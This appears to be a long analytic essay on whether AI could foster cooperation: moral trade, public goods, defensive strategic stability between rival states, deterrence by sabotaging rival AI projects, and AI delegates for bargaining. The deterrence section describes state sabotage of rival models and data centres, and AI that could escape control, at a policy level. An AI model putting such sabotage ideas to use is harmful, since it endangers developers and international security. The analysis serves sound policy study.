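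Suppose there are a billion reachable galaxies, and the minority starts with 1 per cent of them. Trade lets the minority achieve all but a billionth of what it considers possible, instead of about 1 per cent. The majority gives up 99 per cent of the galaxies but loses almost nothing it cares about, so it would accept even a small amount in return. Similarly, a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, despite owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

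Other differences between groups create similar opportunities. Some may want stars with habitable planets, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some may want their resources soon, while others are happy to wait or to take the risk that aliens already occupy a distant galaxy.

The deal requires the majority to care very little about distant galaxies. But the majority will be very rich too, and once their ordinary wants are satisfied, they may start wanting galaxies for copies or monuments of their own. They must also tolerate what the minority does with its share. Anyone who thinks a galaxy full of engineered bliss is an abomination would want a lot in return for allowing it.

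### Why two linear views gain little

If both sides want every galaxy, dividing the galaxies between them won't fully satisfy either. They may still find a hybrid good, which serves both views at once. For example, one group may care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If each uses its half of the resources alone, each achieves 50 per cent of what it considers possible. They could instead pool their resources to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each group considers that society 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, both do better than they would alone.

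As Forethought notes, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each of two equal parties with linear preferences would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require one good that is nearly ideal according to a hundred different views, which is unlikely.

For many pairs of views, pooling resources will not come close to doubling the value each side gets. People with linear views want the most value per unit of resources, and the best way to produce it may be highly specific to each view. Suppose the ideal mind on one view feels only uniform bliss, while the ideal mind on another pursues difficult ambitions and fulfils them. If each group values a mind designed to do both at less than half its own ideal, both do better by using their resources separately.

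People whose values look similar can be especially poor trading partners. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both value worship but follow different gods. No act of worship satisfies both, so either would probably gain more from trading with someone who cares mainly about the environment.

### Whether people will come to agree

None of this would matter much if people's values converged, and people today seem to agree on a lot. People with very different outlooks want health, wealth and freedom, and many of their disputes are about facts rather than values. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

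Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement may end once people have health and wealth. People with different goals can agree on these because they are useful for almost any purpose. Somebody who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and somebody who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences will both fund a hospital. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the first will want to increase pleasure further, perhaps until people have few meaningful preferences left, and the second may think the result is worse than before.

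They give two further reasons not to expect much from present agreement. First, some of it comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Second, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who start together are close after ten metres whichever way they go, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People able to redesign their own minds could diverge even further.

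Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which should remove some disagreements. But people might choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they dislike. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would come to agree. Even two utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure would still need to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

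This weakens Drexler's claim less, since everyone could be far better off than today by the time people disagree about the ideal use of galaxies. But an agreement made while everyone wanted hospitals might not last once that disagreement begins, which could weaken his claim more.

### Values with and without a ceiling

How far trade can make up for disagreement depends largely on whether value has a ceiling. On a bounded view, a future can be so good that more resources add almost nothing, while on an unbounded view, such as a linear one, there is always more to gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that trade would probably lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the possible value, if the correct view is bounded and nobody carries out threats to make the world worse by another party's standards. If the correct view is linear, they conclude that trade probably would not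 lead to such a future, unless that view is unusually compatible with the others.

If people carry out some threats, the prospects are good only on bounded views where good things can make up for bad ones and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones. On some other views, a small amount of deliberate harm could outweigh everything else.

Trade still made MacAskill more hopeful. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. Some views could be almost fully satisfied with a tiny fraction of the universe. Since nobody knows which view is right, MacAskill and his co-author think it would be sensible to devote that fraction to them.

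### What many people want a little

Large groups can also gain by cooperating to provide moral public goods, even if all their members have linear preferences. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but that each values too little to pay for alone. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of himself or with happy civilisations, which everyone else values too, but he values the copies a thousand times as much. Acting alone, everyone chooses copies. If they all switch to civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much as his one galaxy of copies, so he is a thousand times better off by his own standards.

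A more detailed example adds a shared good to the utility function described earlier. Each person values this good one five-billionth as much as he values copies of himself. Total wealth is $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Ordinary consumption | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
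| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

On these figures, each of the ten billion people has a utility of 260 if everyone acts separately and 505 if everyone contributes. But someone who keeps their own $10,000 while all the others contribute gets 755, so the group faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would fund shared goods, but now doubts it. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if a single person refuses. If it requires only 90 per cent to sign, each person is tempted to let the others pay. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers to spread power widely under governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

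It also considers a stranger solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason as you do, your decision to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too. Someone who acts on such evidence has no reason to free-ride, and even a dictator would have a reason to contribute. But this works only if a disputed theory of rational choice is correct and the agents' decisions are correlated strongly enough.

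The main argument also depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. Cooperation would not change how much such people give. Under some other assumptions, a dictator whose personal wants are soon satisfied would spend more on the shared good than a cooperating population, because he would have only his own wants to satisfy first.

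The groups that form may also include only part of humanity. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a good that everyone shares. He would do better to join with a billion fellow nationals than with ten billion people worldwide. The national group is a tenth the size, but each contribution is worth a hundred times as much to him, so the total is worth ten times as much. His rivals can reason the same way, and each nation then funds a project that the others don't value. A group could also agree on something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers far too severely.

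Rivalry between two governments is the hardest case for this argument. If they have equal resources and linear preferences, and each matches the other's contributions, every dollar one gives up buys two dollars of the shared good. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if each government values a dollar spent on the shared good more than half as much as a dollar spent on its own projects. When a million people cooperate, each needs to value it only more than a millionth as much. Moral public goods therefore do little to reconcile two rival governments unless the governments already care about much the same things.

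## Strategic stability between AI-enabled rivals

Two governments may both prefer sharing a much larger total to fighting over it and still go to war because each fears what the other might do. Drexler's argument therefore also needs strategic stability, a condition in which no side gains by striking first or racing for dominance. He thinks advanced AI could provide it.

### The security dilemma

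No world government protects states from one another, so each state looks after its own safety. The security dilemma is that in doing so, it often makes others less safe. For example, a state that builds a fleet to protect its shipping can also use it to blockade its neighbours.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Jervis gives the example of the British and German navies before the First World War. The British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half right because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British navy could already seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

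Jervis argues that the strongest force behind the security dilemma is how much a state loses if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of revolutions on the Continent, while Austria, which had strong powers on its borders, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The exception is a state that is safe only because it is stronger than everyone else, since it can use its safety as a base for exploiting them.

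The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a state's rivals can tell its defensive forces from its offensive ones. These two factors give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell the forces apart | The most dangerous case: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays | A milder dilemma: new arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from the rival's |
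| Rivals can tell the forces apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; an aggressor's purchases give warning | The safest case: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to the case where defense has the advantage but states can't easily tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 looked more like the most dangerous case, where the weapons are just as hard to tell apart but offense has the advantage, because its leaders thought attack had a great advantage. Jervis thinks they misunderstood the technology of the time, which could have put them in the safest case, where defense has the advantage and states can tell the weapons apart. What leaders believe about weapons can therefore matter as much as what the weapons can do.

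When neither side can protect its cities from nuclear attack, a missile that can only hit cities is defensive, because its owner would fire it only in retaliation. A shield over the cities is offensive, because a state with a shield could attack without fearing retaliation. In the 1970s, missiles on submarines came close to the safest arrangement. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they couldn't sink the other side's submarines, so each side could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

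### More defence than any attack could overcome

Drexler wants AI to move rivals into the safest of Jervis's cases. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he proposes that rivals build defences on a massive scale while verifying that nobody builds the offensive weapons to match. The defences would neutralise existing weapons and, together with the checks, keep out new ones. Drexler does not claim that AI will make defence cheaper than attack, weapon for weapon. He calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states build offensive and defensive forces on roughly the same scale.

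Suppose, for illustration, that an attack drone costs $1 million and shooting one down costs $5 million. If attacker and defender spend the same amount, the defender can stop only one drone in five. Now suppose the rivals agree to keep no more than 1,000 attack drones each, and each spends $20 billion on defences. Each can then stop 4,000 drones, four times as many as the other has, even though stopping a drone still costs five times as much as building one. To break through, a side that cheated would have to build more than 3,000 extra drones before its rival noticed and responded.

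This requires industry that can produce defences very quickly. Drexler expects AI to provide it, and thinks states could transform their forces in years, or possibly months. But fast industry also helps cheats. A hidden factory making 100 drones a day would use up the margin in a month, and one making 1,000 a day would use it up in three days. If industry is slow, the margin lasts longer, but the rivals also wait longer for their defences.

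The plan also requires inspectors who can tell defensive systems from offensive ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspectors could do this for AI itself, in their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to deliberately make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

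Better sensors could reveal preparations for an attack, but they could also find the submarines that a state relies on to retaliate.

The drone example doesn't apply to biology, because a state can't shoot down a pandemic as it can a drone. In a note to his essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler suggests that even if an engineered pandemic were impossible to stop, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. That would mean watching every capable laboratory, including those in countries that never joined the agreement. Drexler admits that intervention on this scale suggests "dystopian prospects", but argues that any realistic answer to them will have to include advanced AI.

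Drexler expects AI to help defend against cyberattacks by producing software that people can verify as secure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is less hopeful and sees a strong advantage for attackers in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the net effect in cyberspace is unclear if both sides have equally good AI, because AI would also help defenders find and fix their weaknesses. On land, Fearon's guess supports Drexler. He thinks better surveillance and targeting should help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground.

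Nuclear weapons are the hardest test because even a very good defence lets through terrible damage. If it stops 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads, ten get through. Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence is very unlikely even with superintelligence, and adds that a state facing such a defence could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities instead. Building even a partial defence could be dangerous. The first state to protect its cities would be free to threaten others, so rivals would have to build their defences in step. Drexler calls for coordinated deployment and expects AI to help plan it, but he doesn't set out a sequence that would keep both sides safe at every stage.

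He offers general reassurance in what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." If "properly positioned" means positioned well enough to succeed, the sentence is true but gives no reason to think defenders will manage it against a rival that will also have advanced AI.

### Drexler's payoff table

*Coercive Cooperation* presents the choice between two great powers as a table. A's payoff comes first.

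| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A seeks defensive stability | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks dominance | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The bottom right is an arms race that either side might win. Drexler thinks governments end up there because no state will accept subordination and they assume defensive stability is technically impossible, so the race looks like the only realistic option.

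Officials sometimes overlook the cooperative option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

Drexler claims that states would cooperate if they had mutual confidence and made informed, rational choices. His own numbers don't support this if they choose only once. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking dominance and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks dominance, A gets −100 by cooperating and an average of 0 by also seeking dominance, assuming even odds of winning the race. A does better by seeking dominance whatever B does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A knows that defensive stability is feasible and is certain that B will cooperate, it gains 5 by seeking dominance instead.

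Perhaps Drexler means "mutual confidence" to include confidence that cheating would fail. According to a note to the essay, any path to defensive security must include confidence-building measures. But the table assumes that cheating always succeeds.

### How likely detection must be

The calculations here use Drexler's payoffs but are not his. Suppose A cheats and B has a chance d of finding out in time to respond. The result is a race worth 0 if B finds out in time, and dominance for A, worth 100, otherwise. Cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − d) to A on average, so cooperation, which is worth 95, is at least as good once d reaches 5 per cent. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still detect enough of them to remove A's incentive to cheat.

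The threshold is low only because Drexler values dominance barely above cooperation. He bases the gap on material welfare, and concedes that this may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or regaining sacred soil. If dominance is instead worth 300 and defeat −300, with an even race still worth 0, the probability of timely detection, d, must be at least 68 per cent, since 300 × (1 − d) must be no more than 95.

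Detection deters A less when it comes late. Suppose that by the time B responds, A's head start makes the race worth 50 to A instead of 0. The chance of detection needed to deter A then rises from 5 to 10 per cent when dominance is worth 100, and from 68 to 82 per cent when it is worth 300. If the head start makes the race worth more than 95 to A, even certain detection won't deter it.

Once detection is likely enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which A should cooperate only if it is confident enough that B will too. The table shows how confident A must be, assuming that each side is equally likely to catch the other cheating in time.

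| Chance of timely detection | Confidence A needs in B if dominance is worth 100 | Confidence A needs in B if dominance is worth 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | no level is enough |
| 80% | 21% | 63% |
| 95% | 5% | 16% |

Good detection therefore reduces the need for trust as well as the temptation to cheat. But when dominance is worth 300, detection has to be very good before two suspicious governments will cooperate. Some of the preferences considered earlier, such as a desire to outrank a rival or see it defeated, would raise the value of dominance.

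### Coercive cooperation

If one rival, A, comes to see that both sides could be secure while the other, B, still aims for dominance, Drexler recommends that A pressure B to accept an arrangement that would benefit them both. He calls this coercive cooperation. The pressure is meant to overcome B's ignorance, inertia and distrust, whereas ordinary coercion seeks concessions.

Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A state that promises to defend its homeland gives a warning, since everyone can see that it would want to do so. A state that promises a nuclear strike in defence of an ally makes a threat, since carrying it out might be disastrous for that state. In an AI race, state A can warn its rival, state B, that continuing may destroy them both. B doesn't have to believe any promise from A, because the danger comes from the race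 itself. Some officials in B probably agree already, so A should avoid a public confrontation that would make it harder for them to say so.

Drexler doesn't expect anyone to stop competing soon. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he suggests that early competition in offensive weapons may lay the foundation for a later switch to defensive ones. Weapons makers and intelligence agencies would keep their budgets and might gain new work, so they would have less reason to resist the switch.

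The weak point is what A should conclude if B refuses. Drexler says that a refusal would signal potential hostility if B understood that mutual security was feasible, and that A could then naturally step up its military preparations. But A will find it hard to know what B understands. B may simply doubt that the defences will work, or suspect that A, who proposed them, knows of a flaw. Jervis warns that a state may build up its arms out of fear, and that a rival who takes this for aggression can create a needless conflict. If A similarly mistook B's refusal for hostility, A's build-up would seem to confirm B's suspicions, and the two would be back in the security dilemma.

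### Whether uncertainty favours restraint

Drexler emphasizes uncertainty. Nobody in an AI race can predict how fast the technology will advance, what weapons a rival will invent, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. He thinks this uncertainty will last and will increasingly push governments to look for alternatives.

His numbers strongly support this. If A's chance of winning the race is q, the race is worth 200q − 100 to A, so A should prefer racing to reliable cooperation only if it is at least 97.5 per cent sure of winning. If dominance is worth 300 and defeat −300, the threshold falls to 66 per cent. Two governments that each thought they had a 70 per cent chance of winning would then both choose to race. Both sides can easily be overconfident when there is little evidence about who would win.

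Governments may also be uncertain about what a rival is doing now, and that uncertainty is more likely to cause fear than restraint. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, murky period before artificial general intelligence arrives. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises.

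Drexler's table leaves out the option of attacking first. Suppose an attack on B's AI projects would leave A with a payoff of −40 after B retaliated. If the two are already racing, A does better to attack once it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B is about to win. If they are cooperating, A has 95 to lose, so the threshold rises to 69 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a cooperating state would need to see a greater risk before attacking, and that a racing state might attack a rival who was probably not about to win.

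Fear of being attacked makes this worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Drexler recognises part of the problem, noting that if one power became confident of winning, its adversary might see an existential threat that called for a pre-emptive strike. The uncertainty he counts on could thus disappear just when the rivals most need restraint.

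Kreps concludes that faster progress might be safer, provided rivals can track one another's through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She also hopes AI will help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, since Kreps wants speed only with transparency. But racing rivals have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

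Some uncertainty may calm rivals down. Fearon points out that if commanders suspect an enemy has penetrated their computers, they can't be sure that any complicated operation will work. He thinks this worry could be a mild force for peace if both sides have it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different way to discourage a race. They argue that a great power will sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate that power or escape control. Because everyone can foresee this, they argue, nobody will gain by bidding for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between AI superpowers.

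A state could start by spying on a rival company's messages, then secretly steal its models or spoil their training. After that, it could openly attack data centres or power stations, first with software and then with missiles. The last step would be wider hostilities. The three authors doubt that any state could protect itself by putting its data centres underground. Building there could take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still leave the data centres vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

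They want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. At least for data centres, this conflicts with Drexler's plan to make everything of value safe. They want a state's most powerful AI to stay exposed so that nobody can use it to dominate others. A government that protected its data centres purely for defence could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

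The most systematic criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Refining MAIM* sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line that a state must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible. MIRI replies that companies are automating research gradually, so there may never be a clear moment to act. A model built to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can make it more capable after training. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to secure them by threatening sabotage, and a state can't make that threat effectively until it knows what its rival is doing.

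AI Frontiers adds that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American competitors. A state might miss such an advance and fail to act in time, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence and attack an ordinary cloud computing project. The rival might not tolerate the spying needed to tell the difference, because it could also be used to steal the rival's methods.

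Sabotage may also do too little. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that MIRI describes, China and the United States often sabotaged each other's projects, which delayed the projects without stopping them. Delay could help if the rivals used it to negotiate, but it is a weak deterrent to a government that believes its survival is at stake. To make the threat stronger, a state would have to target things other than AI, which would bring it closer to general war.

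Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may be unable to identify the saboteur or retaliate. That makes sabotage more tempting, but it also leaves both sides unsure of the rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The first claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that the result would be stable, because states may sabotage one another without ever agreeing on what would provoke an attack or make it stop.

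Some critics share the plan's aim but would change the plan. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience brings the last two proposals closer to Drexler's view, since a state that expects to survive a rival's first move has less reason to act early.

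### Whether a short lead could become decisive

The case for sabotage, like the case for racing, depends on the possibility of a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might provide one by making submarines visible, locating every mobile missile launcher, or designing a missile shield that works. Any of these could undermine a rival's ability to retaliate.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the present pace. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but detection technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of the submarines' service. At that speed, a six-month lead would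 equal five years of research at the present pace.

They do not predict this. They say very few measurements exist of how AI affects science, though they think the case for a large effect is getting stronger. They also describe how one extra step of foresight could suddenly give one side an advantage. Suppose one side's AI can foresee the results of ten successive decisions and its rival's can foresee eleven. The rival can then set a trap that looks attractive for ten steps and turns out badly for the first side at the eleventh.

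One paper distinguishes between gradual and abrupt gains from AI. If the gains come gradually, the weaker side has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate being behind. If they come abruptly and quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker side may prefer to attack first. The national security leaders interviewed for the paper did not agree on which to expect, and none claimed to be able to predict the future.

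Fearon gives the strongest reasons to doubt that a lead in AI could be decisive against a nuclear power. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If the attack involved 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that every step worked would be only 37 per cent. A worried defender could add decoys, choose its plans at random, or move submarines into a large lake. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

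To field new weapons, states must also build factories, train people and reorganise their armed forces, and Fearon expects these tasks to limit what even a superintelligence could do quickly. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly compares the competition to a marathon in which states have to spread AI through their economies. Another RAND analysis argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption.

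These delays complicate Drexler's plan. If AI lets states design and deploy new weapons within months, they could build his defences quickly, but a rival could also gain a decisive advantage quickly. If deployment takes many years, a short lead matters less, but the defences arrive too late to prevent the most anxious part of the race. His plan works best if countries can build defences much faster than rivals can secretly develop ways to get around them.

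On present evidence, a short lead in AI seems unlikely to give one state control over a nuclear-armed rival that takes sensible precautions. But leaders may not believe this. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, stresses that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Precautions such as hiding bombs abroad or loading targets into missiles in advance also make accidental war more likely.

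Fearon's argument also does not apply to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons. He thinks early users of advanced AI could gain battlefield advantages over such states, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The great powers could therefore be secure against one another while their smaller neighbours became easier to conquer.

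## How AI could help parties find, check and enforce agreements

Rivals who no longer fear each other still have to find a bargain, agree on its terms and make sure everyone keeps it. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that parties will bargain to an efficient outcome if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a factory can earn an extra $10 by emitting smoke that does its neighbour $6 of harm. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory buys her permission for between $6 and $10. If the factory has a right to pollute, she would have to pay it at least $10 to stop, which is more than the $6 that clean air is worth to her. The factory emits the smoke in both cases, and the initial right affects only how much each party gains or loses. If the harm were $15, the air would stay clean in both cases.

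Coase knew that real bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, learning facts, negotiating, and checking and enforcing a deal. When these exceed the gains, a deal that would otherwise have benefited everyone doesn't happen.

### What AI could do about each cost

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI delegate, a system that negotiates or acts for a person or organisation. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines something similar and thinks AI is already causing transaction costs to collapse.

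A delegate could start by looking for partners. Someone who wants to share a commute can ask a few colleagues, but her delegate could compare her route with those of everyone in the city. Forethought expects even near-term AI to help groups find deals that benefit all of them. But easier searching can also make it harder to tell who is seriously interested. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that AI lets job applicants send hundreds of tailored applications, so an application no longer shows that the sender really wants the job.

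The parties then need facts. AI could estimate how a new building would affect the light, noise and rent of every household nearby, a task for which hiring human experts would be far too expensive. Each side may distrust forecasts from the other side's AI, so the parties would also need ways to check them.

A delegate has to learn its owner's interests before it can state them. Krier imagines one that has learned that its owner will put up with loud music on Saturday but not Sunday, and would share a car if doing so added less than ten minutes to the journey. The delegate could negotiate on these terms with thousands of others at once.

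Some matters are too small or too urgent even for that. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI system should then estimate the agreement the parties would have reached. It could simulate their bargaining, or save effort by following a rule or a precedent. One way to score an agreement is to multiply the parties' gains over having no agreement. If two parties split a gain of 4 equally, the score is 2 × 2 = 4. A split of 3 and 1 scores 3, and a split that leaves one party with nothing scores 0. The system chooses the method with the best expected score after subtracting a penalty for the time and computing it uses. This seems sensible for household robots, but nobody has consented to an estimated agreement, and a government is unlikely to accept an estimate from its rival's AI.

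Sensors and software could check whether each party has done what it promised. An escrow account, which holds one party's payment until the other delivers, could enforce many small deals without a lawyer.

All this requires competent and loyal delegates, and researchers have only begun to test for these qualities. Companies will also design delegates with their own profits in mind. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, argues that results will depend partly on whether agents can work across platforms or only within one. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that because people design their agents strategically, somebody should mediate the design to promote fairness, efficiency and stability.

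### A factory and 10,000 residents

One of Krier's examples is a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The figures here are illustrative and not his. Suppose the factory would gain $10 million and the residents would suffer $6 million of harm, an average of $600 each. The residents have a right to clean air, so the factory needs their permission. A deal could create a net gain of $4 million.

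Without AI, each resident's agreement might take $500 worth of work by lawyers, experts and the resident herself. The total, $5 million, is more than the whole gain from a deal, so nobody tries. Instead, a planning authority decides for everyone, or the factory looks for an official who will side with it. If delegates cut the cost to $1 per resident, bargaining costs only $10,000. The factory could then pay residents an average of $800, leaving them on average $200 better off, and keep nearly $2 million for itself. If the harm averaged $1,200, the delegates would quickly find that no deal was worth making.

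Krier thinks delegates would particularly help people who now have little influence. A multinational can pollute a Brazilian favela more easily than a rich resort, even if the favela suffers more harm, because its residents find it hard to organise. Their delegates could form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price.

Making bargaining easier doesn't make people bargain honestly, though. If the factory needs every signature and 9,999 residents settle for $600, it has just over $4 million left, and the last resident can demand nearly all of it, so everyone would like to be last. Once the average demand rises above $1,000, the deal collapses. More discussion between the delegates doesn't solve this, because their statements carry no penalty and bind nobody. A loyal delegate might well claim that its owner won't accept less than $900 whether or not this is true, so the factory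 has no reason to believe it.

Free-riding is the corresponding problem when the factory has the right to pollute. Suppose the smoke would do $1,500 of harm to each resident, or $15 million in total. The residents should pay the factory $10 million to stop, which would cost each of them $1,000 and leave them each $500 better off. But a resident who keeps her $1,000 breathes the same clean air as the others. Her delegate can promise to contribute, collect 9,999 similar promises, and then not pay. A binding contract would stop her from breaking her promise, but she can refuse to sign it, as people might with the moral public goods discussed earlier.

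### Krier's remedies

Krier proposes a voluntary "bargaining club" to deal with holdouts. Each resident privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same payment if the deal goes through. Asking for more won't increase a resident's payment and might prevent the deal, so Krier argues that residents do best to be honest. This is right as long as no single resident's minimum sets the payment for everyone.

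The club works well if everyone suffers about equally. Suppose 9,900 residents would each suffer $500 of harm, and 100 families with asthmatic children would each suffer $10,500. The total is still $6 million, but a common payment high enough to compensate everyone would cost $105 million. Paying each household for its own harm would cost only $6 million, but then every household has a reason to claim that somebody has asthma. The club encourages honesty by paying everyone the same amount, but this gives up individual prices, which are one of the main attractions of having delegates.

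He also suggests charging each owner a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. At 2 per cent a year, someone who demanded $10 million to block a project would pay $200,000 a year. But a family that truthfully claimed $10,500 would also pay $210 a year. A voluntary club can't collect such a fee from people who stay outside and hold out, so a government would probably have to impose it.

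Krier accepts that his system needs a state. Courts must enforce the contracts, and democratic politics must settle who starts with which rights. The state must also forbid some risks outright, because nobody can bargain with a terrorist who intends to release a pathogen.

Krier also acknowledges a problem that he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In a commitment problem, a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. For example, a ruler may promise not to seize residents' money, but no court can make him keep his word. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage rulers from cheating. That may help inside a country with a free press and elections, but rival states have no court above them to enforce a deal.

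### Coalitions without a ruler

In 2026 Nora Ammann proposed "stable win-win coalitions" as a way to cooperate without a dominant power. She wants to avoid a future where a single actor imposes its will on everyone else, and also one where competition gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help people compete, including much of what they value.

Her coalitions would include both people and AI systems. Members need to understand the world and their own interests well, bargain easily, and assure one another, without revealing their secrets, that they will keep their agreements. Part of what they gain from cooperating would go to shared defences, such as secure software and early warning of epidemics, and part to benefits that only members enjoy.

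A coalition could reduce free-riding by reserving some benefits for members. Clean air reaches even a neighbour who refuses to pay for it, but a coalition can withhold its medical tools or cheap electricity from outsiders. If these benefits are valuable enough, members will pay their share of the defences to stay in.

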